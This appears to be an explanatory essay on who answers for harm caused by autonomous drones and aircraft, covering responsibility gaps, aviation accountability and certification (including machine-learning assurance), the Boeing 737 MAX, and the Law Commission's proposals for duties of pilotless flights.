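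The worry about engineers is only partly fair, since Simpson and Müller treat the tolerance level as a moral judgement and make public authorities responsible for regulation. The complaint about standards is harder to answer. Engineers can measure how often a drone with fixed software fails in a mapped corridor, but if a machine's software keeps changing with use, earlier measurements may no longer apply.

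### Three losses besides blame

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that the focus on blame has obscured other things people can lose when machines decide. They call the gap that worried Matthias and Sparrow a gap in culpability, meaning blame for wrongdoing based on intention, knowledge or control, and they add three more gaps.

Moral accountability is the duty to explain one's reasons to other people. A doctor who relies on an AI system for a diagnosis may be unable to tell her patient how she reached it, even if the diagnosis is correct and nobody blames her for anything. Public accountability is the duty of public bodies to explain themselves to a forum that can question and judge them. When a government buys software to make decisions, discretion passes from officials to programmers and data analysts, often in private firms. Some contractors that ran welfare systems for American states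 could not or would not say why those systems had failed.

Active responsibility is the forward-looking duty to promote shared values and prevent harm. People can fail in this duty long before an accident, for example when an engineer assumes that safety is somebody else's job.

These gaps can arise even when the software does not learn, because many people in a large organisation may each contribute a little to a bad outcome. Political theorists call this "the problem of many hands". The gaps also need different remedies: a diagnostic system with intelligible reasoning would help a doctor talk to her patient, but it would not make an engineer care about safety.

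An organisation can owe an explanation for something a fully autonomous system did, even if it could not stop the event, so Lacher and colleagues can let authority pass to a machine while keeping accountability with people. They distinguish explicit accountability, which laws, regulations or agreements spell out, from implicit accountability, which people infer from training and common practice. In automated self-separation, the operator would be explicitly accountable to the regulator. The developer would be implicitly accountable to the operator, and also explicitly accountable to the regulator if the regulator certified the system. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) similarly concludes that current governance instruments do not permit people to delegate accountability to AI that writes, defends and attacks software.

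Imposing this duty on an operator is fair because the operator chose to run the service and can give its account and be cleared, which automatic blame would not allow. The duty becomes unfair if the regulator ignores the account, or if the company shifts the blame to a junior employee who was nominally watching. It can also be too weak. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci observe that a rich company may just pay its fines, so the threat of losing permission to fly may deter it more.

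### Could the machine answer for itself?

In 2017, the European Parliament adopted a resolution on civil law rules for robotics that raised the idea of electronic personality. A company is a legal person that can own property and owe money, and an advanced robot might gain a comparable status. A person injured by the robot would then have a claim against it.

A drone has no money, though, so its operator, manufacturer or insurer would have to provide the money. The injured person could get the same amount more directly from an operator that has to pay regardless of fault. Treating the drone as a separate legal person might even leave her worse off, if the law let the company limit its losses to whatever it had put in the drone's account.

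Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that deciding who pays does not settle who is responsible or how to prevent the next accident. Liability also does nothing about reckless conduct that happens to injure no one. They warn that legal personhood for machines could draw attention away from the people who design and manage them.

Compensation is also different from punishment. Sparrow considers docking a robot's wages, restraining it or destroying it, and concludes that none of these would punish a machine that cannot suffer. If the purpose of punishment is to prevent a repetition, engineers can achieve that by changing the software, but people make that repair and the machine has still not answered for anything.

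Battaglia (2026), in *Personal Autonomy and Autonomous Systems*, reaches a similar conclusion from Fischer and Ravizza's theory, which Matthias used to excuse the makers. Under this theory, a person is morally responsible for an action only if they had "guidance control" over it. Guidance control requires the process that produced the action to be moderately responsive to reasons, so that the person can recognise moral and practical considerations and act on them. The process must also be the person's own, meaning that they understand how their actions come about and accept responsibility for them.

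Battaglia denies that a drone meets the first condition just by swerving away from a crowd when it would have flown straight on along an empty street. She argues that responsibility exists between people who can demand reasons from one another and respond to blame with a justification or remorse. Machines cannot recognise anyone's right to demand reasons, and they cannot take ownership of how they decide.

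This is convincing for the drone, whose software does nothing of the kind. It is less conclusive for AI systems that already offer reasons for their actions and revise their answers when challenged. Battaglia would call this simulated morality, but she offers no test for telling it from real morality. She also thinks her account supports the view that it is wrong to give machines authority over life and death, however advanced they are. A machine's inability to bear responsibility cannot establish that by itself, or it would count equally against pacemakers. It does mean that when a machine causes harm, people should look for a person or organisation to answer for it.

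### The injured bystander

Suppose Wednesday's drone loses its satellite position signal halfway across town. It falls back on estimating its position from its own movements and landing at the nearest prepared site. The estimate drifts, and the drone comes down in a car park next to the site and breaks a woman's arm.

She will probably want to know why. If the company arranged to keep the flight records, it can probably reconstruct what happened with the help of the manufacturer, which knows how the fallback works. If a neural network classified the car park as clear, they may be able to show which images it received and what it output, but not why.

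Nobody could have corrected the drone's course during the flight, but afterwards the company can ground its fleet, the manufacturer can improve the fallback, and the regulator can tighten the operating limits. These changes may protect other people, though they won't heal the woman's arm.

Compensation is the simplest part, at least in Britain. *Aviation Autonomy* expects strict liability to continue for air carriers that use autonomous aircraft, so a company covered by those rules would have to compensate the woman. The Law Commission adds that product liability may need more work where aircraft rely on AI. That matters mainly if the company wants to recover the money from the manufacturer, since the woman can claim from the company.

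Blame depends on what went wrong. If the company ignored a warning about signal interference, its managers are to blame. If the manufacturer knew about the drift and hid it, the manufacturer is to blame. Anyone who jammed the signal on purpose is to blame, and so is the regulator if it carelessly approved a fallback that was too weak. But if the interference was extremely rare and everyone met a reasonable standard, nobody deserves blame, just as nobody did for the bridge in the flood.

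| What the woman may want | Who can provide it | When no one can |
|---|---|---|
| An explanation | The company and the manufacturer | The records are missing or the software is too opaque |
| Correction during the flight | Nobody | Always |
| Correction afterwards | The company, manufacturer and regulator | The cause remains unknown |
| Compensation | The company | It has neither money nor insurance |
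| Someone to blame | Whoever neglected a duty | Everyone met a reasonable standard |

Blame can also be divided among several parties so that each bears only a little. Perhaps a mapping firm placed the landing site two metres too far east, a technician postponed a sensor check by a day, and a manager launched in wind just below the limit. Each made a small mistake that would normally have been harmless, and it would be unfair to blame any one of them for the whole injury. The company still has to account for all three mistakes, because its duty to answer does not depend on finding one main culprit.

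Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn that when people can regularly escape blame, they have less reason to be careful, and victims may look for a scapegoat. Compulsory compensation and the threat of grounding give the company other reasons to be careful, but they may not satisfy the woman, who could receive a full explanation and a fair payment and still have nobody to resent. The same could have happened on Monday if lightning had struck the piloted drone. Investigators would at least have asked whether the pilot reacted as a good pilot should, which they could not ask on Wednesday because there was no pilot.

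Although the company was not to blame for the first accident, it now knows that a lost signal can send the drone into a car park. If it keeps flying without reassessing that risk, and the same fault injures someone else, it can no longer claim that it did not know.

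## How does aviation make people accountable for safety?

The drone company now has to find out why its fallback failed and prevent it from happening again. Airlines have had that duty for decades, and Lacher and colleagues describe aviation's safety culture as a model for healthcare, nuclear energy and railways. The system depends on people making the important decisions in flight and on engineers writing down beforehand what each piece of software should do. Nobody makes decisions in flight on Wednesday's drone, and engineers who use machine learning no longer write down much of what the software should do.

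### From the captain to Congress

Suppose an airliner takes off with a newly repaired hydraulic pump. The pilot-in-command, usually the captain, has final authority over the flight and may break the flight rules as far as an emergency requires. She is also accountable for making sure the aircraft is airworthy, although she did not repair the pump or watch anyone do it. She checks that a licensed mechanic has signed the logbook. The mechanic is accountable for the work, the airline for hiring and training him, and the regulator for a licensing process that ensures he is competent. Lacher and colleagues point out that each of them presumes the others are competent because of the positions they hold.

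The operator is the airline, and so many people can contribute to a company's decision that nobody seems to have made it. European rules therefore require an airline to name an accountable manager, and American rules require an accountable executive. This person, often the chief executive, must control the money and staff that safety depends on, so they can't excuse a failure by saying, as a safety manager could, that the board refused to pay for new pumps.

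Pilots, mechanics and controllers hold personal licences, so they answer to the regulator as well as to their employer. The airline also answers to the regulator for its licensed employees. If it sends a pump to an outside firm, that firm answers to both the airline and the regulator, and the airline still answers to the regulator for the repair.

The manufacturer holds the design approval, or type certificate. To get it, the manufacturer must show the regulator that the design meets the safety rules. Afterwards it must report dangerous defects that appear in service, and the regulator can order every airline flying that type to inspect or modify its aircraft.

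Air traffic controllers are accountable for issuing clearances that keep aircraft apart, and pilots are accountable for complying with them unless doing so would be unsafe. Controllers do not set the minimum distance between aircraft. If one aircraft follows another at the prescribed distance and the first one's wake flips it over, the people who chose that distance have to explain their choice, because the controller did the job correctly.

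Politicians hold the regulator accountable, often after fatal crashes. A ValuJet crash in 1996 drew attention to the conflict between the US regulator's duties to promote and police the aviation industry, and Congress removed the FAA's duty to promote it that year. After a Colgan Air crash in 2009, Congress made the FAA set a minimum level of experience for airline pilots.

### Duties that nobody wrote down

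Most of these duties are explicit, so one party has the authority to hold another to account, often with a stated penalty. Nobody has that authority when accountability is implicit and rests on training and custom. For example, pilots flying by sight at a small airfield rely on each other to follow the customary traffic pattern. Controllers likewise have an implicit duty to pilots not to give them needless manoeuvres.

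An implicit duty can become explicit after somebody neglects it. Several well-known accidents happened after a captain made a bad decision that the rest of the crew did not challenge. The captain was explicitly accountable, but the others had missed a chance to prevent the accident. Airlines responded with crew resource management, training that makes it explicit that anyone who knows of a danger must speak up.

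According to Lacher and colleagues, the aviation community tolerates some vagueness about such duties because it trusts itself to work out afterwards what went wrong. They doubt that this tolerance will extend to automation, since Americans seem less comfortable with ambiguity and failure in technology than in people. They also warn that demanding too much explicit accountability from new operations could hold them back without making them safer.

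Automation adds a more practical reason to remove the vagueness. A pilot can learn a custom by flying with other pilots, but conventional software follows a custom only if someone has written it into the code. Once an engineer has to specify who gives way, the operator and the regulator can no longer leave that decision to courtesy. Lacher and colleagues propose that automated aircraft share their intended routes, respect right of way and give way to conventionally flown aircraft. They want the industry to standardise these practices and regulators to approve them.

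### Why people own up

Trust that aviation will find out what went wrong depends partly on safety management systems. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for aviation, requires airlines and other organisations to have them. An airline has to look for hazards, reduce the risks and keep checking whether its precautions work. If three crews report nearly lining up with the wrong runway at the same airport, the airline can change its briefing before a crew lands on the wrong one.

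Those crews are admitting to mistakes, and they will stop if the airline punishes them for it. Aviation therefore tries to maintain a "just culture", in which people can report honest errors without fear. European law does not protect gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts, and a regulator can still suspend a licence. Lacher and colleagues write that accountability is about improving safety, not punishment. That goes too far if it suggests that a failure has no consequences, since a pilot may have to retrain before flying again.

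After an accident, investigators work separately from the courts. Under international rules, their only purpose is to prevent another accident, not to apportion blame or liability. The US National Transportation Safety Board is independent of the FAA, so it can criticise the regulator. Flight recorders supply evidence that does not depend on anyone's memory or honesty. One records what the aircraft and its controls did, and the other records the sounds in the cockpit. On a flight without a crew, the cockpit recording would contain no discussion of what anyone thought was happening.

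### One catastrophic failure in a billion hours

Before an airliner carries passengers, engineers list the ways its systems could fail and classify each failure by its worst likely effect. The worse the effect, the rarer the failure must be. The FAA's current guidance for large aircraft, *AC 25.1309-1B*, expresses the likelihood of a failure as an average probability per flight hour. A failure's class also largely determines how strictly developers must check the software involved, on a scale from Level A down to Level E, which covers software with no effect on safety.

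| Class | Effect of the failure | Maximum probability per flight hour | Usual software level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | May happen during an aircraft's life | D |
| Major | A significant loss of safety margin, perhaps with injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Hazardous | A large loss of safety margin, with a few people badly hurt or killed | 1 in 10 million | B |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion | A |

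The one-in-a-billion figure dates from a rough calculation that Vertical's *Understanding Aircraft System Safety Assessments* sets out. In the 1970s there were about four accidents per million flight hours worldwide. If aircraft systems caused a tenth of them, that made four per 10 million hours. Regulators wanted an improvement, so they set a goal of less than one per 10 million. They then assumed that a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, and divided the allowance equally:

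10⁻⁷ per hour ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per hour

The target applies to each catastrophic failure condition, not to the whole aircraft. In a fleet of 5,000 aircraft of one type, each flying 3,000 hours a year, a single condition exactly at the target would destroy one aircraft about every 67 years. With 100 such conditions, the fleet would lose one about every eight months. The number 100 was an assumption of convenience, and a machine with many more ways to fail would need a stricter target for each to be equally safe.

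Engineers can't fly a new design for billions of hours before it enters service, so they calculate the probability of failure from the failure rates of parts and from how the parts back each other up. They are not allowed to rely on this calculation alone. Under the FAA's *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), no single failure should prevent continued safe flight and landing. Designers also had to assume further failures on the same flight, unless the combination was extremely improbable.

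The severity class of a failure depends on the crew as well as the aircraft. Losing an altitude reading may be a nuisance if a pilot can check a second display, but it could be catastrophic if the reading feeds software that nobody can override. Engineers who remove the pilot from an aircraft therefore have to reclassify its failures.

### Tracing software to its requirements

Calculating a failure rate for software makes little sense, because code does not wear out and a programming error produces the same wrong result whenever the same circumstances arise. Regulators instead look at how the developers wrote and checked the code. The standard they accept for this is DO-178C (ED-12C in Europe).

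Suppose the parcel drone must fly to the nearest prepared site when its battery falls below 25%. Under DO-178C, engineers would break this requirement into more detailed ones, such as how long a low reading must last before the drone reacts. They would link each detailed requirement to the code that implements it and to tests, perhaps with the battery at 24%, 25% and 26% and with a broken sensor. Reviewers can also trace the code back to the requirements, and if they find code that no requirement calls for, the developers have to justify or remove it.

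The developers then measure how much of the code their tests ran. At Level C, the tests must run every statement. At Level A, they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For the rule "land if the battery is low and the site is clear", the tests must vary the battery and the site separately.

This paperwork helps with accountability because an investigator can start from what the drone did, find the code that caused it, and trace that code to the requirement and the people who approved it. However, it only establishes that the software meets its requirements. If 25% was too low for a flight into a strong headwind, verified code would still bring the drone down short of the site.

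### Software that learns from examples

The drone also uses a camera and a neural network to judge whether a landing site is clear, a judgment no engineer can write as a rule about pixels. The developers show the network thousands of labelled pictures, and a training program adjusts its numerical weights until the network labels them correctly. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for two helicopter manufacturers and an avionics company, explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* why the usual methods are hard to apply to this approach.

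They stress that a trained model is neither random nor unpredictable, since it responds consistently to similar inputs. But nobody can link a particular weight to a particular requirement. Measuring how much of the code the tests have run is also useless, because every picture exercises the whole network to some degree, so a single test can reach 100% coverage. And a model that does well on its training pictures may fail on something new, such as a wedding marquee.

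EASA's answer is "learning assurance", which extends the checks from the code to the data and the training. EASA developed its foundations with the company Daedalean. For the landing camera, it would mean roughly these steps:

1. Define where and when the camera has to work, such as over towns in daylight.
2. Collect pictures that represent those conditions, check their labels, and keep separate sets for training and testing.
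3. Train the network before the flight, then freeze it.
4. Test it on pictures it has not seen, and put a measurable bound on how much worse it may do on new ones.
5. Confirm that it still performs as well on the drone's small onboard computer.
6. Record how each version came about, so that engineers can trace an odd result to the data or training behind it.

Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, with requirements going down one side and tests coming up the other. Learning assurance adds a second V for the data and training, which makes a W. EASA also wants systems to record data for accident investigators and to provide explanations that suit whoever needs them. An engineer might need to know which part of an image influenced the network, while a pilot might only need to know that the camera's reading is uncertain.

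The FAA has approached the problem through individual projects. In one, it agreed with Collins Aerospace on how to demonstrate the safety of a small neural network that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots. The company deliberately chose a function rated Level D, which means a failure would do little harm. In this case, that is because the pilot decides whether to follow each suggestion.

The FAA also objects that a draft international standard, ED-324 (ARP6983 in the United States), focuses too much on how developers build a model. The agency would rather see measurements of the finished model, including its expected error and its sensitivity to small changes in the input. Both kinds of evidence are necessary, because a careful process can still produce a poor network, and a network can score well on test pictures that leave out things it would get wrong, such as marquees.

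Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes the European Cockpit Association, a pilots' organisation, as saying that "black box" systems are unsuitable for safety-critical uses and that AI must meet the same standards as everything else. EASA agrees if "the same standards" means the same level of safety. If it means the same kind of proof, neural networks cannot meet them, because nobody can trace their weights to requirements as DO-178C expects. Learning assurance has to substitute for that proof, and people in the industry have far less experience of how well it works.

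Europe's aviation rules for AI are still mostly proposals. EASA published NPA 2025-07, its first set of proposed rules on trustworthy AI, in November 2025, in response to the European Union's AI Act. Public comments closed in March 2026, and in September EASA had still not published its responses, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal, which EASA had planned for 2026, will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation. The AI Act itself mostly leaves civil aviation to aviation law, as Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) explains.

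ED-324 is late too. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the committee drafting the standard, gave June 2026 as the target publication date. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), published that month, still listed the standard as under development.

These documents also leave out the hardest cases. The first issue of ED-324 stops at Level C, and EASA will initially refuse machine learning in Level A or B components. Both also exclude systems that keep learning in service. NPA 2025-07 covers AI that assists people or works with them, while EASA's guidance on "advanced automation" is only a draft from June 2026. If an air taxi had no pilot, on board or remote, and depended on a neural network to land, it would fall outside all of the first rules, because an error could kill everyone on board and nobody could correct it. EASA's list of questions for regulators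 includes who remains responsible for a decision or action under advanced automation.

### Who pays the injured

Compensation depends much less on how the software works. On most international flights, the Montreal Convention of 1999 makes the airline strictly liable if an accident on board, or during boarding or leaving, kills or injures a passenger. Since December 2024, strict liability has applied up to roughly $200,000 per passenger (151,880 special drawing rights, a unit based on major currencies). The airline can reduce the payment if the passenger's own negligence contributed to the injury.

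Above that amount, the airline still has to pay for proven losses unless it shows that it was not negligent or that someone else was solely to blame. A passenger therefore does not have to find out whether a pilot, a sensor or a neural network caused the accident. The airline, which has more money and technical knowledge than the passenger, can sue the manufacturer afterwards.

The Convention does not cover people on the ground, whose protection depends more on where they live. In Britain, the Civil Aviation Act 1982 protects them through strict liability, which also covers anything that falls off an aircraft in flight. A treaty signed in Rome in 1952 also imposes strict liability, but neither Britain nor the United States ratified it. In most American states, the woman with the broken arm would have to prove that somebody was negligent. Full autonomy would make that harder, because there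 would be no pilot whose mistakes she could point to.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

All these safeguards existed when two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months of each other. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed in March 2019, killing all 157.

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted higher and further forward. In some steep manoeuvres they made the nose rise too easily, so Boeing added software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), to push the nose down by moving the horizontal tail. The aircraft had two sensors measuring the angle at which the wing met the air, but MCAS used only one at a time. On both flights that sensor gave a false high reading. MCAS pushed the nose down, the pilots pulled it up, and after a few seconds MCAS pushed again. The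 Lion Air captain countered MCAS more than 20 times.

MCAS, which contained no machine learning, did what its requirements specified, so tracing every line of code to a requirement could not have exposed the danger. The mistake lay in the requirements and in the assumptions about the crew. Boeing classed an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", two steps below catastrophic, because it expected pilots to recognise the problem and correct it within seconds. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing had not tested whether pilots would do this amid the many other alarms that a faulty sensor would set off.

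Boeing was in effect relying on pilots to back up a system they did not know about. The FAA had agreed to leave the system out of the pilots' manual, and pilots moving from the previous 737 needed no simulator training. Boeing had known since 2017 that a warning meant to show when the two sensors disagreed did not work on most of the aircraft. After the first crash, Boeing told airlines to use an existing procedure that switches off the motor moving the tail. The Ethiopian crew did so, but at high speed they could not move the tail by hand, and they switched the motor back on.

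The FAA missed the danger partly because its knowledge of MCAS was fragmented. Boeing had designed MCAS for rare high-speed manoeuvres and later extended it to low speeds, letting it move the tail about four times as far. The FAA officials who decided what pilots needed to learn did not know about the change. The FAA had also delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees, who could face pressure from their employer.

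Lacher and colleagues argue that confusion about accountability arises when people don't divide a function finely enough, and they want one clearly accountable party for each part. The Boeing 737 MAX shows a weakness in this proposal. Different people were accountable for the software, the sensors, the manual and the training, but the danger came from the combination. Each could assume the other parts were sound, so somebody also has to be accountable for how the parts work together.

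Boeing and its employees faced very different consequences afterwards. Regulators grounded the MAX worldwide, for 20 months in the United States. Boeing dismissed its chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, who left with about $62 million in benefits and stock. In 2021 the company admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, and it agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge. Most of that went to airlines, and $500 million to the victims' families. Prosecutors tried only one person, a former chief technical pilot, and a jury acquitted him. Prosecutors reopened the case against Boeing in 2024 for breaking the agreement, but a judge dismissed it in November 2025 at the government's request.

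FAA officials had to explain themselves to Congress. In 2020, Congress passed a law that requires manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems and gives the FAA more say over the company employees who act on its behalf. Investigators explained the crashes, and the families received compensation. Many of the families also wanted individuals punished, but no court convicted anyone.

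Boeing also changed the aircraft. MCAS now compares both sensors, acts only once each time the reading is too high, and can never overpower a pilot pulling back on the controls. Pilots have to use a simulator to practise handling a failure. The sensor comparison would help an aircraft with nobody at the controls, but the training and the pilot's ability to override MCAS would not.

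## Who takes over the pilot's duties when no pilot can intervene?

Overriding faulty software is only a small part of an airline captain's job. Before take-off she checks that the aircraft is fit to fly and refuses to carry dangerously drunk passengers. In the air she follows the rules unless safety forces her to break them. Afterwards she reports any bird strike that did serious damage. If nobody can intervene during a flight, each of these duties must pass to someone else, become a requirement for the aircraft's design, or disappear.

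How easily a pilot's duty can pass to someone or something else depends largely on when the pilot performs it. People on the ground can inspect an aircraft before take-off and report a bird strike after landing. During the flight, the machine has to do whatever the pilot would have done. Engineers can build in some of these duties, such as staying above a minimum height, but the ability to recognize when a rule does not fit the situation is much harder to build in.

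The Law Commission's final report, *Aviation Autonomy*, published on 20 May 2026, goes through these duties one by one. Its 38 recommendations are not law, and the British government has a year from publication to respond in full. The Commission makes firm recommendations about autonomous drones. For autonomous passenger aircraft, it mostly states a preference, because too little is known about how they would operate. It does not expect such aircraft to fly autonomously in the medium term.

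### Duties that the aircraft has to meet

British law sorts uncrewed flights into three categories by risk. "Open" flights need no permission in advance, "specific" flights need an authorisation from the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), and "certified" flights, which include all passenger flights, are regulated much like crewed aviation. The law allows autonomous flights only in the last two categories. Wednesday's parcel delivery would probably be a specific flight.

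At present, the operator of an autonomous flight in the specific category must allocate the remote pilot's in-flight duties to somebody. The Commission doubts that this makes sense. An employee could accept the duty to avoid helicopters, but she could do nothing about a helicopter in the drone's path. Recommendation 25 of *Aviation Autonomy* would instead require the operator to use an aircraft that can do the following by itself:

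- keep to the limits and conditions of its authorisation;
- avoid any risk of collision with a crewed aircraft, and end the flight when continuing may endanger other aircraft, people, animals, property or the environment;
- obey the restrictions that apply in particular zones or airspace;
- follow the operator's procedures;
- stay away from emergency response work, unless the emergency services have given permission.

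The company would then be responsible for its choice of aircraft, and would no longer have to find a person to hold duties that nobody could perform. The duty is to choose an aircraft that *can* do these things. If a drone does them all for two years and then falls through a greenhouse roof, the company has not necessarily broken this duty, although it would still have to pay for the damage.

Limits and zones are the easiest items on the list, since engineers can program a boundary and test whether the drone crosses it. Ending a flight that "may" endanger something is harder, because every flight carries some risk and an early landing in a busy street could be more dangerous than flying on. Someone has to decide beforehand how much risk is too much, and the Commission leaves technical details of this kind to the CAA.

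The last item is hard to reconcile with full autonomy. If a house on its route caught fire after take-off, Wednesday's drone would have to recognise the smoke or the fire engines for itself. The fire service could instead broadcast an electronic restriction that every drone obeys automatically, which would probably be more reliable. But a fire officer could then turn the drone away in mid-flight, so a human would still be able to intervene. The safest way to meet this duty may be to give up some autonomy.

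Recommendations 26 and 27 would require flight data recorders on autonomous drones and autonomous passenger aircraft. The Commission wants them because recordings help accident investigators prevent the next accident. Recordings can also help injured people find out what happened. After the accident in the car park, the injured woman's chance of an explanation depended partly on whether the company had arranged to keep its flight records. These recommendations would take that choice away from the company.

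### The operator, the crew or a "flight supervisor"

British law has no operational rules for an air taxi that carries passengers across a city with no pilot, either on board or remote. The Commission therefore started from the duties it wants to give the remote pilot of a passenger aircraft, and asked who would hold them if there were no remote pilot.

It considered three models. The operator could take over the duties and delegate the work to its staff or to equipment, such as a sensor that confirms the luggage is secure. The cabin crew and ground crew could take them over directly. Or the law could create a "flight supervisor", who would be legally responsible for duties such as pre-flight checks, safety briefings and accident reports, but could not change the aircraft's course. The industry uses "flight supervisor" differently, for someone who can override the aircraft and therefore counts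 as a remote pilot.

The 2024 consultation paper for *Aviation Autonomy* gives the best reasons for having a flight supervisor. Air traffic controllers and other authorities would know whom to call. If an air taxi strayed towards an airport and did not respond, the supervisor could not turn it round, but she could tell the controllers where it was programmed to land, and they could move other aircraft out of the way. Naming one person would also show how seriously the law takes protecting passengers.

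The paper also said it would be inappropriate to make her responsible for the safe operation of an aircraft she could not control, so the duty to avoid collisions would have to go to the operator. She could carry out most of the pre-flight checks, but perhaps not the check that the aircraft will stay within its operating limits throughout the flight, since that partly means guaranteeing what happens later. International law is another obstacle, because the Chicago Convention envisages a pilot.

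Giving the pilot's duties directly to the crew would assign them to the people who do the work. However, the person who loads the bags and the person who checks the seat belts might work for different firms, and neither would be responsible for the whole flight. The Boeing 737 MAX showed that dividing responsibility this way can be dangerous.

The Commission prefers to give the pilot's duties to the operator, which would also be legally responsible for the overall safety of the flight. The operator could still appoint a flight supervisor to carry them out. There is also a commercial argument for making one party clearly responsible. According to the impact assessment for *Aviation Autonomy*, insurers struggle to price a risk when the law does not specify who is responsible for a duty, so they may charge more or refuse cover, and some useful services may never start.

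| Duty | Holder when there is a pilot | Proposed holder when there is none | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping a drone within its limits, zones and procedures | Remote pilot | The operator, by using an aircraft that can comply | Few, if the limits are precise |
| Avoiding collisions and ending a dangerous drone flight | Remote pilot | The operator, in the same way | Deciding how much risk is too much |
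| Keeping a drone away from emergency work | Remote pilot | The operator, in the same way | Emergencies that begin after take-off |
| Checking a drone before flight | Remote pilot | The operator, as the law already provides | Few |
| Checking a passenger aircraft's condition and load | Pilot | The operator (preference only) | Few |
| Giving briefings, checking seat belts and refusing drunk passengers | Pilot | The operator (preference only) | It needs staff or cameras |
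| Keeping order on board | Pilot | The operator (preference only) | Perhaps nobody is there to act |
| Reporting bird strikes and avoidance manoeuvres | Pilot | The operator (preference only) | The aircraft has to detect them |
| Breaking a rule to save the aircraft | Pilot | Undecided | It depends on judgement |

In 2024 the Commission provisionally made the operator responsible for keeping drunk passengers off remotely piloted aircraft, because a pilot in a distant control room could hardly tell who was drunk. In 2026 it gave the duty to the remote pilot instead, because the pilot has the final authority to refuse to begin the flight, even if ground staff check the passengers. By that reasoning, the duty belongs to whoever can refuse to begin the flight. On a fully autonomous air taxi the operator has that power until take-off, so the duty can pass to it without much difficulty.

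Keeping order is different because the trouble starts after take-off. The pilot of a crewed aircraft can authorise the crew to restrain a violent passenger. The Commission wants remote pilots to have the same power. It also wants passengers to be able to restrain someone without permission if they reasonably believe it is immediately necessary and cannot practicably reach the pilot. In a four-passenger air taxi without a pilot, a flight supervisor could order a violent passenger to sit down, and Parliament could make it a crime to disobey. But the supervisor could not divert the aircraft to the nearest landing site where police could meet it. If the other three passengers are too frightened or frail to restrain the violent one, the operator will be responsible for keeping order but have no means of doing so.

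A few duties would apply to nobody if a flight had no remote pilot. For example, the Commission recommends making it a crime to act as the remote pilot of a passenger aircraft while impaired by drink or drugs. As worded, that offence would not apply to such a flight, although a drunk employee who approves a launch in a gale could be just as dangerous. Any law that removes the pilot will need to identify the people whose decisions before take-off have become the critical ones.

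### When control changes hands in flight

An air taxi might also fly itself across the city and have a remote pilot take over for the landing. Under Recommendation 6, if the government allows such switches, there should be rules on the conditions for a transfer and on who is responsible at each stage.

The 2024 paper borrowed the "transition demand" from the Automated Vehicles Bill then before Parliament, which required a self-driving car to issue one before handing back control. An aircraft would have to issue the demand early enough for the pilot to react, and keep flying safely if she did not. The difficult period is between the demand and her response. For example, an air taxi might issue a demand two minutes before landing and hit a crane ninety seconds later, while the pilot is dealing with another aircraft.

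The Commission does not say who should be responsible for those ninety seconds. The fairest rule would leave responsibility with the operator until the pilot has accepted control and had time to understand the situation. If responsibility passed at the moment of the demand, a company could make a pilot responsible for its worst emergencies just before impact. The operator also decides how much warning the software gives and how many pilots are on duty, so it can do more than the pilot to prevent the accident.

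The same rule should apply to unplanned transfers. If a radio link fails, the remote pilot should be held accountable for what she did before the failure and after the link returned, but not for a manoeuvre she could neither see nor stop.

### An organisation in place of a licensed pilot

The United States is preparing to move responsibility to the operator even when someone still monitors the flight. Under Part 107, the FAA's current rules for most commercial drones, a pilot or a chain of observers must keep the drone in sight unless the FAA grants a waiver. *Beyond Line of Sight*, published in August 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how this requirement restricted rescue work after Hurricane Helene in 2024, when drones could have surveyed long stretches of flooded highway. The proposed Part 108 would let approved operators routinely fly drones out of sight.

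The pilot would no longer need a traditional pilot's certificate. The operator would train its own staff and would have to show that its systems meet the safety standards. It would also have to employ operations supervisors to oversee the safety of the whole operation and flight coordinators to monitor individual flights. Requirements would become stricter as risk rises, so a flight over a large crowd would face more of them than one over open country.

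British law would call a flight coordinator a remote pilot if she could order a drone to land, so Britain and the United States could treat similar jobs quite differently. For passenger aircraft, the Law Commission wants the person who can intervene to hold a licence and have a commander's responsibilities. Part 108, the US rule for drones, would put most of the responsibility on the coordinator's employer.

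CSIS approves of this because it matches how companies actually run drone fleets. A coordinator may follow a flight using software she did not choose, on a drone whose maintenance she did not supervise, so it would be unfair to treat her as the captain. But a personal licence also protects the public, because a pilot who could lose it has a strong reason to refuse when her manager tells her to fly in bad weather. A coordinator without a licence has less reason and less authority to refuse.

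The FAA would therefore have to inspect companies well enough to make up for the lost check on individuals, and CSIS has doubts that it can. The proposal gives little guidance on maintenance compared with the rules for workshops that repair crewed aircraft, and CSIS warns that routine flights without enough inspectors or enforcement powers could undermine public confidence. It also notes that the National Football League recorded more than 2,800 drones in restricted airspace near its stadiums in the 2023 season, up from a dozen in 2017. These figures show that drones in general are hard to police, but they are little evidence of whether approved companies would break the rules.

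Some duties would also move from the operator to companies that supply data. The FAA has proposed a companion rule, Part 146, to oversee companies that provide drone operators with automated data services, such as information about other traffic. In Britain, the Law Commission expects traffic services for uncrewed aircraft to be largely digital, without a human controller, and recommends a way to certify the companies that provide them. Providing such a service with equipment that the CAA has not approved would be a crime. If a drone hits another because a data company sent an outdated position, the operator will have followed the best information it had, and the data company will be the main party that has to account for the collision.

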